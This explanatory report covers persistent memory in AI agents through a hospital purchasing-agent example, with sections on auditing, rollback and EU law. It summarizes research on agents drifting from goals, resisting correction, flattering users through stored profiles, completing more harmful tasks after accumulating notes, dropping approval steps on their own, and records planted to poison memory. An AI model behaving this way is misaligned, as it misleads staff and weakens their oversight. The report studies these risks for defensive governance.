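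In a harder test, the earlier agent had spent 32 quarters on a subgoal and failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. These agents could identify their goal without fully acting on it, so asking them about it would have been misleading.

This could be a problem when the hospital replaces its model but keeps the memory store. The old agent's log might contain months of unnecessary express orders, and a new model that resists pressure in every test could still continue placing them. The evidence is limited, because each model had ten runs and all the takeovers under pressure started from the same GPT-4o mini history.

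The effect was much weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the most severe cases first. The drift score was the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, at most four pairs can be wrong, so a queue with one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones scores 0.5.

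In this setting, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well from the pressure test after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio with many tools. A purchasing agent, which handles contracts, open orders and stock, is more like the portfolio manager.

The emergency room test also shows that a low drift score isn't always good. An agent with perfect scores leaves critically ill patients waiting because they have no insurance. Someone would need to be able to change such a goal, which makes the researchers' warning about agents that are hard to correct more concrete.

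Their own results suggest that an agent can resist drift and still accept correction. When the test described earlier replaced the goal partway through a session, GPT-5.1, which had resisted drift best, adopted the new goal immediately. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched, unlike the standard version. An agent that follows the current system prompt closely can be both steady and correctable, as long as only the right people can edit the prompt.

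### Persuasion, reading and research

Other experiments measure changes in what a model says it believes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the same question again. In some tests, the questions concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, and the model spent ten rounds debating another model or reading its attempts at persuasion. In other tests, the model answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control, and the task was to read long political texts or do its own web research.

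The researchers also measured behaviour by having models choose tools or actions that implied a position. A model that favours veganism, for example, might book a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentages of answers and actions that changed, in that order. The persuasion column covers attempts that relied on relevant facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
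| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |

Persuasion had a much larger effect than reading or research. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two kinds of test used different questions. The researchers also chose safety questions on which the models already disagreed, which left plenty of room for one to persuade the other.

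Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to relevant facts, but the percentages don't show which. The gap between answers and actions is more worrying for the hospital. After doing research, GPT-5 changed only 2% of its answers but 10% of its actions, so a pharmacist who only questioned the agent could miss most of the change. Under persuasion, answers shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

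Models usually shifted towards the politics of the texts they read. To test whether particular facts caused this, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question. With conservative texts chosen for this test, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases, whether 10 or 200 sentences were missing. The general outlook of a long text may therefore influence a model more than any one statement in it, although the method for finding related sentences was rough and may have missed some that mattered. If sales material has the same effect, removing a supplier's false claims from the memory store might not remove the influence of its brochures.

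### Learning and suggestibility

A model can learn from its records only if they influence it. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely the ability to learn from records is tied to being easily misled. An agent answered practice questions, and a second copy of the same model saw the right answers and wrote critiques. For each new question, the agent received the critiques from five similar practice questions and general advice drawn from the whole set. Across six models and seven tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 points compared with using no memory.

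The researchers then gave the agent critiques of the very question it had to answer, some based on the right answer and others deliberately based on a wrong one. They defined suggestibility as

S = accuracy with truthful critiques − accuracy with misleading critiques

On a task of sorting items by several conditions, GPT-5 scored 100% with truthful critiques and 26% with misleading ones, so its suggestibility was 74 points. It had scored 81.6% with no help, so the misleading critiques made it fail many questions that it could have answered alone.

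Models generally gained more from memory where they were more suggestible. Across the 42 combinations of model and task, the Spearman correlation between suggestibility and gain was 0.402, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well two rankings agree. Llama 4 Scout was the least suggestible model on average and had the most limited gains. But when gains from critiques were measured against those from a simpler memory of past questions and their answers, the correlation was only 0.077, which is indistinguishable from zero. Suggestibility seems to help a model use outside information in general rather than critiques in particular.

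The tasks may explain part of the correlation. Most models were almost completely suggestible when they had to guess which films or books a stranger would like. They had no other information, so following the critique was sensible, and memory also tended to help most on these tasks. Still, the result suggests that the hospital can't solve the problem just by choosing a model that is hard to influence, because such a model might ignore the regulator's notice as well as a supplier's false claim.

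### Notes from harmless work

The experiments so far mostly concern one continuous context. An agent with a persistent store brings notes from earlier tasks into new ones, and these notes can make it less safe even if the earlier tasks were all harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents with frozen models collect experience from ordinary tasks and then gave them harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks the agents carried out when using *ReasoningBank*, the system described earlier that stores short lessons. In the last column, longer system instructions replaced the lessons to check whether extra text alone had the same effect.

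| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The same pattern appeared in a simulated household. Retrieving more lessons at once also made the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the lessons describe how to complete a task but rarely when to stop. At the hospital, hundreds of notes on placing orders quickly could make the agent less likely to ask the pharmacist about a suspicious order.

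Some of the increase came from greater skill rather than less caution. The researchers examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some of them, notes had helped the agent write its actions in the correct format, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously failed for technical reasons. This explained up to 39% of the examined cases in the household tests and a smaller share in the web tests.

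The control experiment also leaves another explanation open, because it placed the extra text in the system instructions and didn't test irrelevant text in the space for lessons. That would be worth testing, since the earlier tests of *ReasoningBank* found that agents did about as well with meaningless symbols as with real lessons.

Adding notes about refused requests kept the agents safer but made them complete fewer harmless tasks. For the hospital, a note on exactly when to stop, such as "Ask the pharmacist before ordering from a supplier with no licence on file", would probably cause fewer unnecessary refusals than a collection of notes about past ones.

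In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent carried out 0.6% of harmful instructions before it built up a memory and 20.6% afterwards. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how biased memories changed the settings agents used when calling tools. The settings got worse in every model tested, and even a small share of biased memories could have nearly the full effect. A purchasing agent whose notes describe a manager who hates waiting might similarly compare three suppliers instead of ten, and each order would still look normal.

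### Memories of people and flattery

An agent that remembers its users may also agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose its memory records that the head pharmacist distrusts generic medicines. When she asks whether a cheaper generic antibiotic is as good as the branded one, the agent may support her doubts instead of correcting them, so the hospital pays more than it needs to.

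In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used 3,298 messages from invented users to test whether a user profile affects how often models agree with claims they should question. Putting a one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

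A profile of somebody else had little effect, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly lowered the rate. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the increase shrank to 2.4 points. These results again suggest that the context's content matters more than its length, although a profile can have less effect when it is further from the message.

The way a system writes its memories can make the problem much worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions with a strong human consensus, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it received the full conversation, and 41.2% of the time with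 Mem0, which stores short facts in place of the original text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%.

Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens for these questions, so a long context can't be the cause. Bensal and colleagues blame how such systems condense conversations, which tends to keep the user's opinion and lose the assistant's correction. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. This is another reason for the hospital to keep its full log and, if it stores opinions at all, to store the assistant's replies with them.

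The damage was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system. Accurate memories could also correct a model, turning 72% to 87% of its initially wrong answers on the moral questions into right ones.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy across 18 models. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The result shows that such failures are easy to find in almost any model, but not how often ordinary users would encounter them.

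The most realistic evidence comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave models memory profiles based on those conversations and tested the models' responses to personal dilemmas. Overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. The newer GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

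### Months of real work

Two weeks is short compared with the years a purchasing agent might be in service, and the participants in that study used a chatbot, not an agent with its own tools. The trading simulations lasted dozens of steps. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after each task, so they don't know whether the changes would last. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, safety fell quickly at first and then mostly levelled off, but it fell further in longer runs of up to 800 steps.

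Short tests can easily miss a rare cause of drift. Suppose one order in 1,000 leads the agent to write a note that shifts its goal slightly. A test of 40 orders would contain no such note 96% of the time. A hospital that places 200 orders a day would get such a note about every five days, and the notes could build up. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that harmful goals in an agent's notes could survive 100 unrelated sessions and pass to a successor model, but the agents in that study had those goals from the start.

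Real work could also limit drift in ways that the simulations don't capture. A nurse would complain if a medicine ran out, the pharmacist would correct a strange order, and consolidation might remove a bad note. But consolidation might also turn a temporary habit into a general rule, and staff might get used to small changes. No published study follows an agent and its growing store through months of ordinary work at a real organisation, so the rate of drift in practice is unknown.

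The tests also simplify the goals. The trading agent had to choose between two opposing aims, and the right choice was usually clear. The hospital's agent has to balance price, reliability, waste and safety, and the right balance changes with the season and the budget. A gradual shift in that balance would be harder to measure than a switch from profit to emissions, because the pharmacists may disagree about which orders were right.

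## Governing and auditing a growing knowledge store

If the agent's balance between price and safety shifts gradually, someone reading its notes might notice before the shift affects many orders. But nobody can read everything in a large store. The company files in Anthropic's wiki test came to about 420 million tokens. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 21,000 hours to read them, or roughly twelve years of full-time work.

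A hospital's store would be far smaller, but it grows every day. If the agent writes three 100-token notes for each of its 200 daily orders, reading them all takes three hours a day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work. The hospital's auditor will likewise have to rely on samples, automatic checks and a store organized so that she can tell where to look.

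### Samples and automatic checks

If 1% of the records are wrong, a random sample of n records contains at least one wrong record with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the records in a store are wrong, a random sample of 300 has at least a 95% chance of including an error, however large the store is. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%.

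However, a random sample of 300 records from a store of 350,000 has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one particular bad record. The auditor should therefore also check the records that could do the most damage, such as those that retrieval returns most often or that determine which suppliers the agent may use.

Software can check every record for simple faults, such as a missing source, an overdue review or a licence status that differs from the regulator's register. Checking whether a source supports a record's claims is harder. In *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, Dolezal (2026) reviewed findings that coding agents had saved in a product made by his company, Dosu. The saved pages connected failures to their fixes, but some gave wrong file paths, and one made a claim that its citation didn't support, an error that software checking only for the presence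 of a citation would have missed.

A model can check notes against their sources during consolidation, but 杨 points out that this takes extra computing power, so an agent can't keep rechecking its whole memory. The model may also repeat the misreading that caused an error.

Researchers have paid less attention to these problems than to storage and search. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works by the stages of a record's life they cover. Of these, 269 cover retrieval and 200 cover writing, but only 88 cover auditing, 66 forgetting and 27 rollback (returning to an earlier state). The survey doesn't include all the relevant literature, but its method probably didn't create the gap, because most of its searches targeted governance and related subjects. The gap is narrowing, as the share of works that cover forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12%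 in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

### What each record should carry

Most of the controls depend on information stored with the record itself. The licence notice might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Supplier A may no longer sell antibiotics |
| Source | The regulator's notice, with a link to the original |
| Writer and time | Head pharmacist, Monday, 10:15 |
| Derived from | Nothing else in the store |
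| Kind | Fact, not instruction |
| Who may change it | Pharmacists only |
| Version | 3, with versions 1 and 2 kept |
| Next review | Daily, against the regulator's register |

A record's provenance consists of its source, writer, time and derivation. If the agent wrote the note itself, the record should name the agent and also link to whatever the agent was reading, because a note taken from a supplier's advertisement deserves less trust than one taken from a signed contract.

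Provenance links help only if somebody follows them, and an agent placing an order can't open every source. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, studied what models check when they can usually open only one source. In the main scenario, the model inherited six one-line notes about running a business from earlier sessions. One note described a targeted discount favourably, but its source reported that customer retention had suffered and prohibited using the discount again.

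In Nakayashiki's earlier experiments, models mostly checked the notes that supported the plan they already had. When an unchecked note contained a rule that was no longer in force, they followed the old rule in about three cases out of four.

The new work covers 16 studies and 179,352 attempts. In several of the studies, Nakayashiki added a line to the store telling the model what to check first. One version gave only the record's ID. Another gave a reason, asking for a record that could invalidate a plan the model was not currently pursuing. Both versions pointed to the same note, but across six models, the models made the right check 35 percentage points more often when given the reason. Claude Opus 5 checked the note in all 40 attempts with the reason and in none of 40 with only the ID.

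When Nakayashiki added the ID after the reason, Opus 5 again checked the right note in none of 40 attempts. Letting it open two sources largely solved the problem. The GPT-5.6 models followed either version. On nine other models, most of them open, the reason had an advantage of only 7 points, which did not meet the standard Nakayashiki had set in advance.

A better-directed check did not always lead to a better decision. When the experiment continued to a decision, giving the reason moved Opus 5's choices towards the current record but moved Fable 5.1's away from it. Most of the studies used one invented business, and they don't explain why the models differ. The hospital would have to test the exact wording on its own model and retest it on any replacement.

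Having the ordering software open the most important sources itself would be more reliable. In Nakayashiki's earlier work, a rule that guaranteed a check of the critical record removed most of the errors, but the experimenter had to know which record was critical. The hospital often knows this, as it does with licences.

### Permissions, versions and rollback

The purchasing agent needs to write notes about deliveries, but it has no reason to edit the purchasing rules or the list of approved medicines, which belong in a read-only store. Outside text, such as supplier emails, can go into a holding area until a staff member approves it.

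Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a product in which developers attach stores when a session begins and can't add or remove any while it runs. The starting settings therefore show an auditor every store the agent could reach. But if the pharmacist discovers that a store is unreliable, she has to end the session to disconnect it. Each store holds up to 2,000 records, so storing 350,000 files at one record each would take 175 stores, and somebody would have to manage the permissions for all of them.

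Version history lets the auditor see what a record contained on the day of an order, even if somebody has since corrected it. The way the hospital retires a store can affect this history. According to i-SCOOP, archiving one of Anthropic's stores makes it permanently read-only and unavailable to new sessions, while deleting it also removes every earlier version.

Rolling back a knowledge store is harder than restoring a file. If the agent writes a false note on 1 June and staff find it on 15 June, restoring the store from 31 May would remove the note, but also two weeks of correct prices and licence notices. Retiring the false note and whatever the agent derived from it is usually better, but this requires links showing which records were derived from the note.

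Neither method reverses the orders. The agent placed about 2,800 in those two weeks, and without a log, staff would have to review them all. If a log shows that retrieval returned the false note for only 35 orders, they can start with those. Ding and colleagues also list rollback as a possible target for attack. Someone who can restore an old version of the store can make a withdrawn licence look valid again, so the hospital should restrict permission to restore as tightly as permission to edit.

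### Facts, instructions and review dates

The agent's instructions should come from a protected file that only authorised staff can change. The harness can label everything else as reference material. If a supplier's email contains the sentence "Always offer us the order first", the model then receives it as a quotation from that email.

Labels reduce the risk but don't remove it. In a test of 37 models cited by Nakayashiki, compliance with the intended order of priority among instructions ranged from 20.5% to 98.2%. A model can also ignore a legitimate instruction, as Opus 5 did when an instruction in the store contained only an ID. Important rules should therefore be in the protected file.

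Records also need review dates. Bronsdon had been using an agent with persistent memory for two weeks when it told him a vendor's approval was still pending, although he had cleared it a week earlier. A review date on the "approval pending" record would have prompted the agent to check.

Expiry should start a review rather than delete the record, because many old facts are still true. A store of 6,000 records, each reviewed every 180 days, needs about 33 reviews a day. Staff can reduce that number by matching the interval to how fast a fact changes, with a few months for prices and several years for a storage temperature. If a fact changes between reviews, the record stays wrong until the next one, which is why the licence notice has a daily check.

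### Auditing one purchase

On Tuesday, the purchasing agent orders 400 packs of antibiotics from Supplier B at €2.10 each. A good log could contain the following entries.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Session starts, with the versions of the model, harness and instructions, and a list of attached stores |
| 09:03 | Search for "amoxicillin supplier" returns version 3 of the licence notice, version 12 of the price list and a note about Supplier C |
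| 09:05 | The model's output gives Supplier A's lost licence as the reason for changing supplier |
| 09:06 | The licence check passes for Supplier B |
| 09:07 | The ordering software sends the order and saves the confirmation |

An auditor can establish from this log that the agent had the current licence notice and that Supplier B was licensed. The price list shows that Supplier C was also licensed and charged only €1.90, so the hospital paid €80 more than it needed to. The third record is the agent's own note from May that Supplier C is slow, and its provenance traces back to a single late delivery.

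The log shows only that the note was in the context, not that it caused the agent to choose Supplier B. The model might have chosen Supplier B because it came first in the price list, because its name was familiar from training, or because the model's output is partly random. The model's stated reason explains why it rejected Supplier A but not why it preferred B to C.

To find out, the auditor can rerun the order with and without the note, as long as the provider still offers the same model. If the agent chooses Supplier B in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 5 of 20 without it, the note clearly mattered. An unchanged result would be harder to interpret. If another record also describes Supplier C as slow, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would change the choice. Ten retrieved records have 1,024 possible combinations, and running each one 20 times would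 take more than 20,000 runs, so the auditor can test only the combinations she suspects.

The log also omits records that the search missed. For example, the store might have held another note that Supplier C had since replaced its delivery company. To find it, the auditor would have to search the store as it stood on Tuesday morning, and the hospital would need to have kept the old versions.

### Deleting a record and everything derived from it

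A sales representative at Supplier C might leave her job and ask the hospital to erase her details. Staff can delete her contact record in seconds, but the agent's log still contains her emails, a note gives her mobile number, and a consolidation run has copied that number to the wiki page about Supplier C. Earlier versions of all these records also remain, along with the vectors the search software computed from them.

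Ding and colleagues distinguish between erasing a record and merely editing the store so that retrieval no longer finds it. They warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. If every derived record lists its sources, software can follow the links from the email to the note and from the note to the wiki page, then delete the note and rebuild the page from the remaining sources. Without those links, staff would have to search for her name, and they would miss a line such as "C's representative was off sick in May", which could still identify her.

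A complete log makes erasure harder, but the hospital can encrypt each person's details with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to erase the details. The rest of the log stays readable. This works well for names and phone numbers in fixed fields, but less well for remarks about people in ordinary sentences.

Erasing her information would be much harder if the hospital had fine-tuned a model on the emails. The hospital could go back to the earlier weights, train again without her emails, and retest the model. It could also try to train the information out of the existing weights, which is called machine unlearning. Unlearning takes less computation, but it is difficult to prove that no question will ever make the model reveal the details.

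An external store avoids this problem for the hospital's own data, but not for anything about the representative in the developer's original training data.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. It normally has a month to respond. The organisation may keep data that another law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims, so the hospital might have to erase the representative's mobile number but be allowed to keep her name on a signed contract.

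The regulation protects people, not companies, so it covers a nurse's complaint or a patient's name in an urgent order but not a supplier's prices. Article 19 also requires the hospital to tell everyone who received the data from it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Regulators have only recently begun to apply these rules to the memory of AI agents. According to Moklabs' *AI Agent Memory & Long-Term State Management Patterns 2026* (2026), the British regulator published its early thoughts on the subject in January 2026, and Spain's data-protection agency published 71 pages of guidance in February.

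Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. These duties were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

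Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new timetable. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Annex III doesn't list buying medicines, and software for purchasing isn't normally a medical device, so these duties probably won't apply to the hospital's agent. That could change if the hospital also used it to decide which patients get a scarce medicine first. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly states the purposes of logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It doesn't specifically require a list of retrieved records, so a system might comply with a log that lacks the detail needed to reconstruct Tuesday's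 order.

Logging can also conflict with erasure, because a detailed log contains personal data. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers logs that the AI Act requires. For logs it keeps voluntarily, the hospital needs a separate justification and a date for deleting the personal details.

### Planted records

People may deliberately put false information where an agent will store it. As with the agent's own wrong guesses, the harm grows the longer the record stays in the store. A false record that affects five orders a week will have affected 60 if an audit finds it after twelve weeks. Ding and colleagues point out that a planted record can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Checking the latest message will then miss the attack, because the harmful text is already in the store.

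Consolidation can also hide where a claim came from. If the agent reads a supplier's false email and summarises it on a wiki page, the page may appear to be the agent's own verified work. One defence is to give each derived record the trust level of its least reliable source. A page built from a signed contract and an unconfirmed email would then count as unconfirmed. But most pages will soon include something from an email, so the rule is practical only for consequential actions, such as adding a supplier or changing the bank account that receives payments.

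Some harmful records arise without an attacker. Ding and colleagues cite research on routine interactions that gradually make an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and widen the range of things it does alone. For example, after the pharmacist has approved 50 urgent orders in a row, the agent might record that urgent orders don't need approval. That note is based on real events, so a check for false sources wouldn't catch it. Separating facts from instructions gives better protection here, because the agent wouldn't have permission to change the approval rule.

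Write permissions reduce the number of people who can plant a record, and provenance makes it quicker to find related ones. Neither shows that a claim is true, since an authorised employee can copy a false statement in good faith. For a licence or a bank account, the hospital can get confirmation from a source that the supplier doesn't control. Little is known about how well an agent recovers after a bad record gets through, because none of the 435 works in the survey reported the success rate of recovering from a corrupted store or the resources required.

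## Testing and resetting an agent as its memory grows

The hospital wants to find bad records in testing, before they affect its orders. One thorough round of tests before the agent starts work is not enough, even though the weights are frozen. The model acts on whatever records retrieval puts in its context, so each test covers the model with only one set of records.

If a store holds 10,000 records and retrieval selects five at a time, the number of possible sets is

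(10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996) / 120 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁷

Testing all the sets at a million per second would take about 26,000 years, and each new record adds another 4 × 10¹⁴ sets. Most would never be retrieved, because five records on unrelated subjects rarely match the same query, but the hospital can still test only a small sample of the rest.

Even thousands of tests can leave much of a memory store untested. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) copied the stores of four memory systems and ran 8,000 tests on each, changing either the question or the store each time. The tests never retrieved 33% to 54% of the records, depending on the system. The tests found 45 to 73 different failures per system, although the stored facts were correct. Sometimes a reworded question made retrieval miss the right record, and sometimes an outdated record ranked above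 its replacement.

### Repeating the same tests on a growing store

Counting an agent's mistakes over time can be misleading about the effect of its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on emails from Enron as the energy company approached collapse. The agent's safety violations increased, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

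The researchers therefore saved a copy of the store after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests on each copy, without letting the agent write to the copies. They also ran each request with no memory. They attributed unsafe behavior to memory only if the agent was safe without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a record.

In a simulated medical office and a simulated university registry, this rate generally rose as harmless records accumulated. It reached 30% to 50% for memory designs that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent records. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, so the store's contents mattered more than their order. The researchers had picked requests that caused a failure in a pilot run, so ordinary requests would fail less often.

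An agent can become unsafe suddenly, without the warning a gradual change would give the hospital. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60, so a year of good results does not guarantee safety the next month. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests agents before they learn anything and again after every update, which suits the hospital better than a single test at release.

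### Safeguards for a system that keeps learning

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several ways for an institution run by AI systems to limit drift. All of them give less power to systems that have worked and learned for a long time, and more to systems that have changed little.

The institution would often return its systems to a thoroughly tested state. Each system would then have less time to stray from its tested behavior, and testers could concentrate on shorter inputs. An external store makes this easy because software can save the whole store and later restore it exactly. Restoring the store works much better than telling the model to disregard what it has learned since. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B a full conversation history and told it to answer as if everything after a certain point had never happened. It scored 19.3% for word overlap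 with the right answers, compared with 36.1% when software restored an earlier version of the store.

Choosing which version to restore is harder. When the researchers asked for a rollback in plain language, the software's first choice was right only 20.5% of the time on the same conversations, so the pharmacist should select versions by number. A rollback also deletes all later versions, which the hospital would need for its audits.

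To give a system a new fact or skill, the paper suggests making the smallest sufficient change to a trusted version and then testing the result. This is difficult with weights because even a narrow update can affect unrelated behaviour. With a memory store, the change can be a single record that staff add to a copy and remove if the test fails.

Some work takes long experience, so the paper adds supervisors that know less than the agent. An AI doing research might spend months on a subject, while copies of it that have spent much less time on the subject have to approve each new design. At the hospital, a second copy of the model could receive the goal text, the purchasing rules and the proposed order, but none of the agent's notes, so a habit that had built up in those notes could not influence the second copy.

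For high-stakes decisions, the institution would start several fresh copies and give them the same evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies could then compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. The hospital might do this before signing a two-year supply contract.

Learning should sometimes change an agent's decisions, so a difference between old and new versions does not prove drift. The paper gives three signs that a better-informed version has drifted:

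- Its wishes contradict values that the original stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice. The purchasing agent might start buying medicines that the hospital has not approved.
- A short but faithful summary of its wishes or reasoning would convince a less-informed version that it had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. One such summary might be "I no longer ask about urgent orders, because the pharmacist always agrees."
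- Its judgement depends on the order of the arguments, or on something else that it would itself consider irrelevant.

The switch away from the unlicensed supplier shows none of these signs. It fits the goal text, and a fresh copy that reads the regulator's notice should make the same switch wherever the notice appears in its context. But the third sign will produce false alarms with language models, because they often overlook a sentence in the middle of a long text. If five copies disagree about a contract, the hospital should first check whether they all used the same facts.

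Stores also allow a test that would be much harder if the knowledge were in the weights. Suppose the pharmacy and the surgical department run separate agents on the same model, and only the pharmacy's agent has begun to favour fast delivery. To find out why, staff can swap copies of the two stores. If the preference moves with the store, the records are causing it. If it stays with the pharmacy's agent, the cause is more likely to be in the instructions or the harness.

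### The same decision with and without a record

In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test each note before an agent may keep it. They return to the decision that prompted the note, run the frozen model with and without the note, and compare the probabilities of the next action. Most of 2,785 notes from a simulated household barely changed these probabilities. Some of the others made a failed action more likely or a successful one less likely.

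Keeping only notes with a large enough effect in the right direction reduced the number of notes by 41%. With the remaining notes, Qwen3.5-27B completed 96.3% of new household tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best rival method. But in the household tests, the method measured a note's effect only on the first token of each action, usually the verb. At the hospital, that would miss a note that changed the supplier, because the action would still begin with "order".

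Suppose the purchasing agent has written the note "Ward staff complain when deliveries are late". The pharmacist wants to know whether the note only gives the agent information or also changes its goal. Supplier C takes three days, while Supplier B delivers the next day and charges €80 more per order. She makes two copies of the memory store, deletes the note from one, and runs three test orders 40 times with each copy. The table shows, with invented numbers, how often the agent chose Supplier B.

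| Test order | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Stock will last two days | 34 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Stock will last 30 days | 2 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Stock will last 30 days, but Supplier C has lost its licence | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The note helps in the first case, where waiting three days would leave patients without medicine. In the second case, the agent pays for speed that nobody needs. The difference in that case is 37.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the last case, the note doesn't interfere with the licence rule.

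Yin and colleagues also give a limit on how much a record can change the expected value of one decision:

change in expected value ≤ α · B

Here α is the total probability that the record moves between actions, and B is the difference in value between the best and worst actions. With α at 0.375 and B at €80, the note can cost at most €30 per order, and it costs exactly €30 if there are only two actions. A note that moved 1% of the probability would cost at most €0.80 per order, but could still waste €160 a day if it affected 200 similar orders a day.

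To apply the paper's advice about small changes, the pharmacist replaces the note with "Use Supplier B if stock will run out before Supplier C can deliver" and repeats the test. If the agent chooses Supplier B in 39, 3 and 40 of the runs, the new note keeps the old one's benefit without giving the agent a general preference for speed.

Such comparisons work only if everything else stays the same. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that models can give different outputs even with randomness switched off, and that tools may return new data on a second run. Its software replays recorded responses for every part of a run except the parts under test. The pharmacist should likewise give both copies the same prices and stock levels.

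When two records contain the same fact, removing only one may change nothing. *MemCredit* (2026) deals with this by testing a record alongside different selections of other records. The hospital could remove all the notes about late deliveries, then add them back one at a time.

### Regression tests for the whole store

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide which updates to an agent's store of skills to accept. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, accepted updates broke 9.5% of the tasks the agent had previously solved on every attempt. By comparison, when an identical version of the agent was run again, it failed 25.9% of such tasks.

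The system accepted updates that had done well in testing, which probably favoured lucky runs, so the result doesn't mean that updating is safer than leaving the store alone. The more useful finding for the hospital is how much an unchanged agent varies between runs, because a pharmacist who ran each test only once would reject many harmless records.

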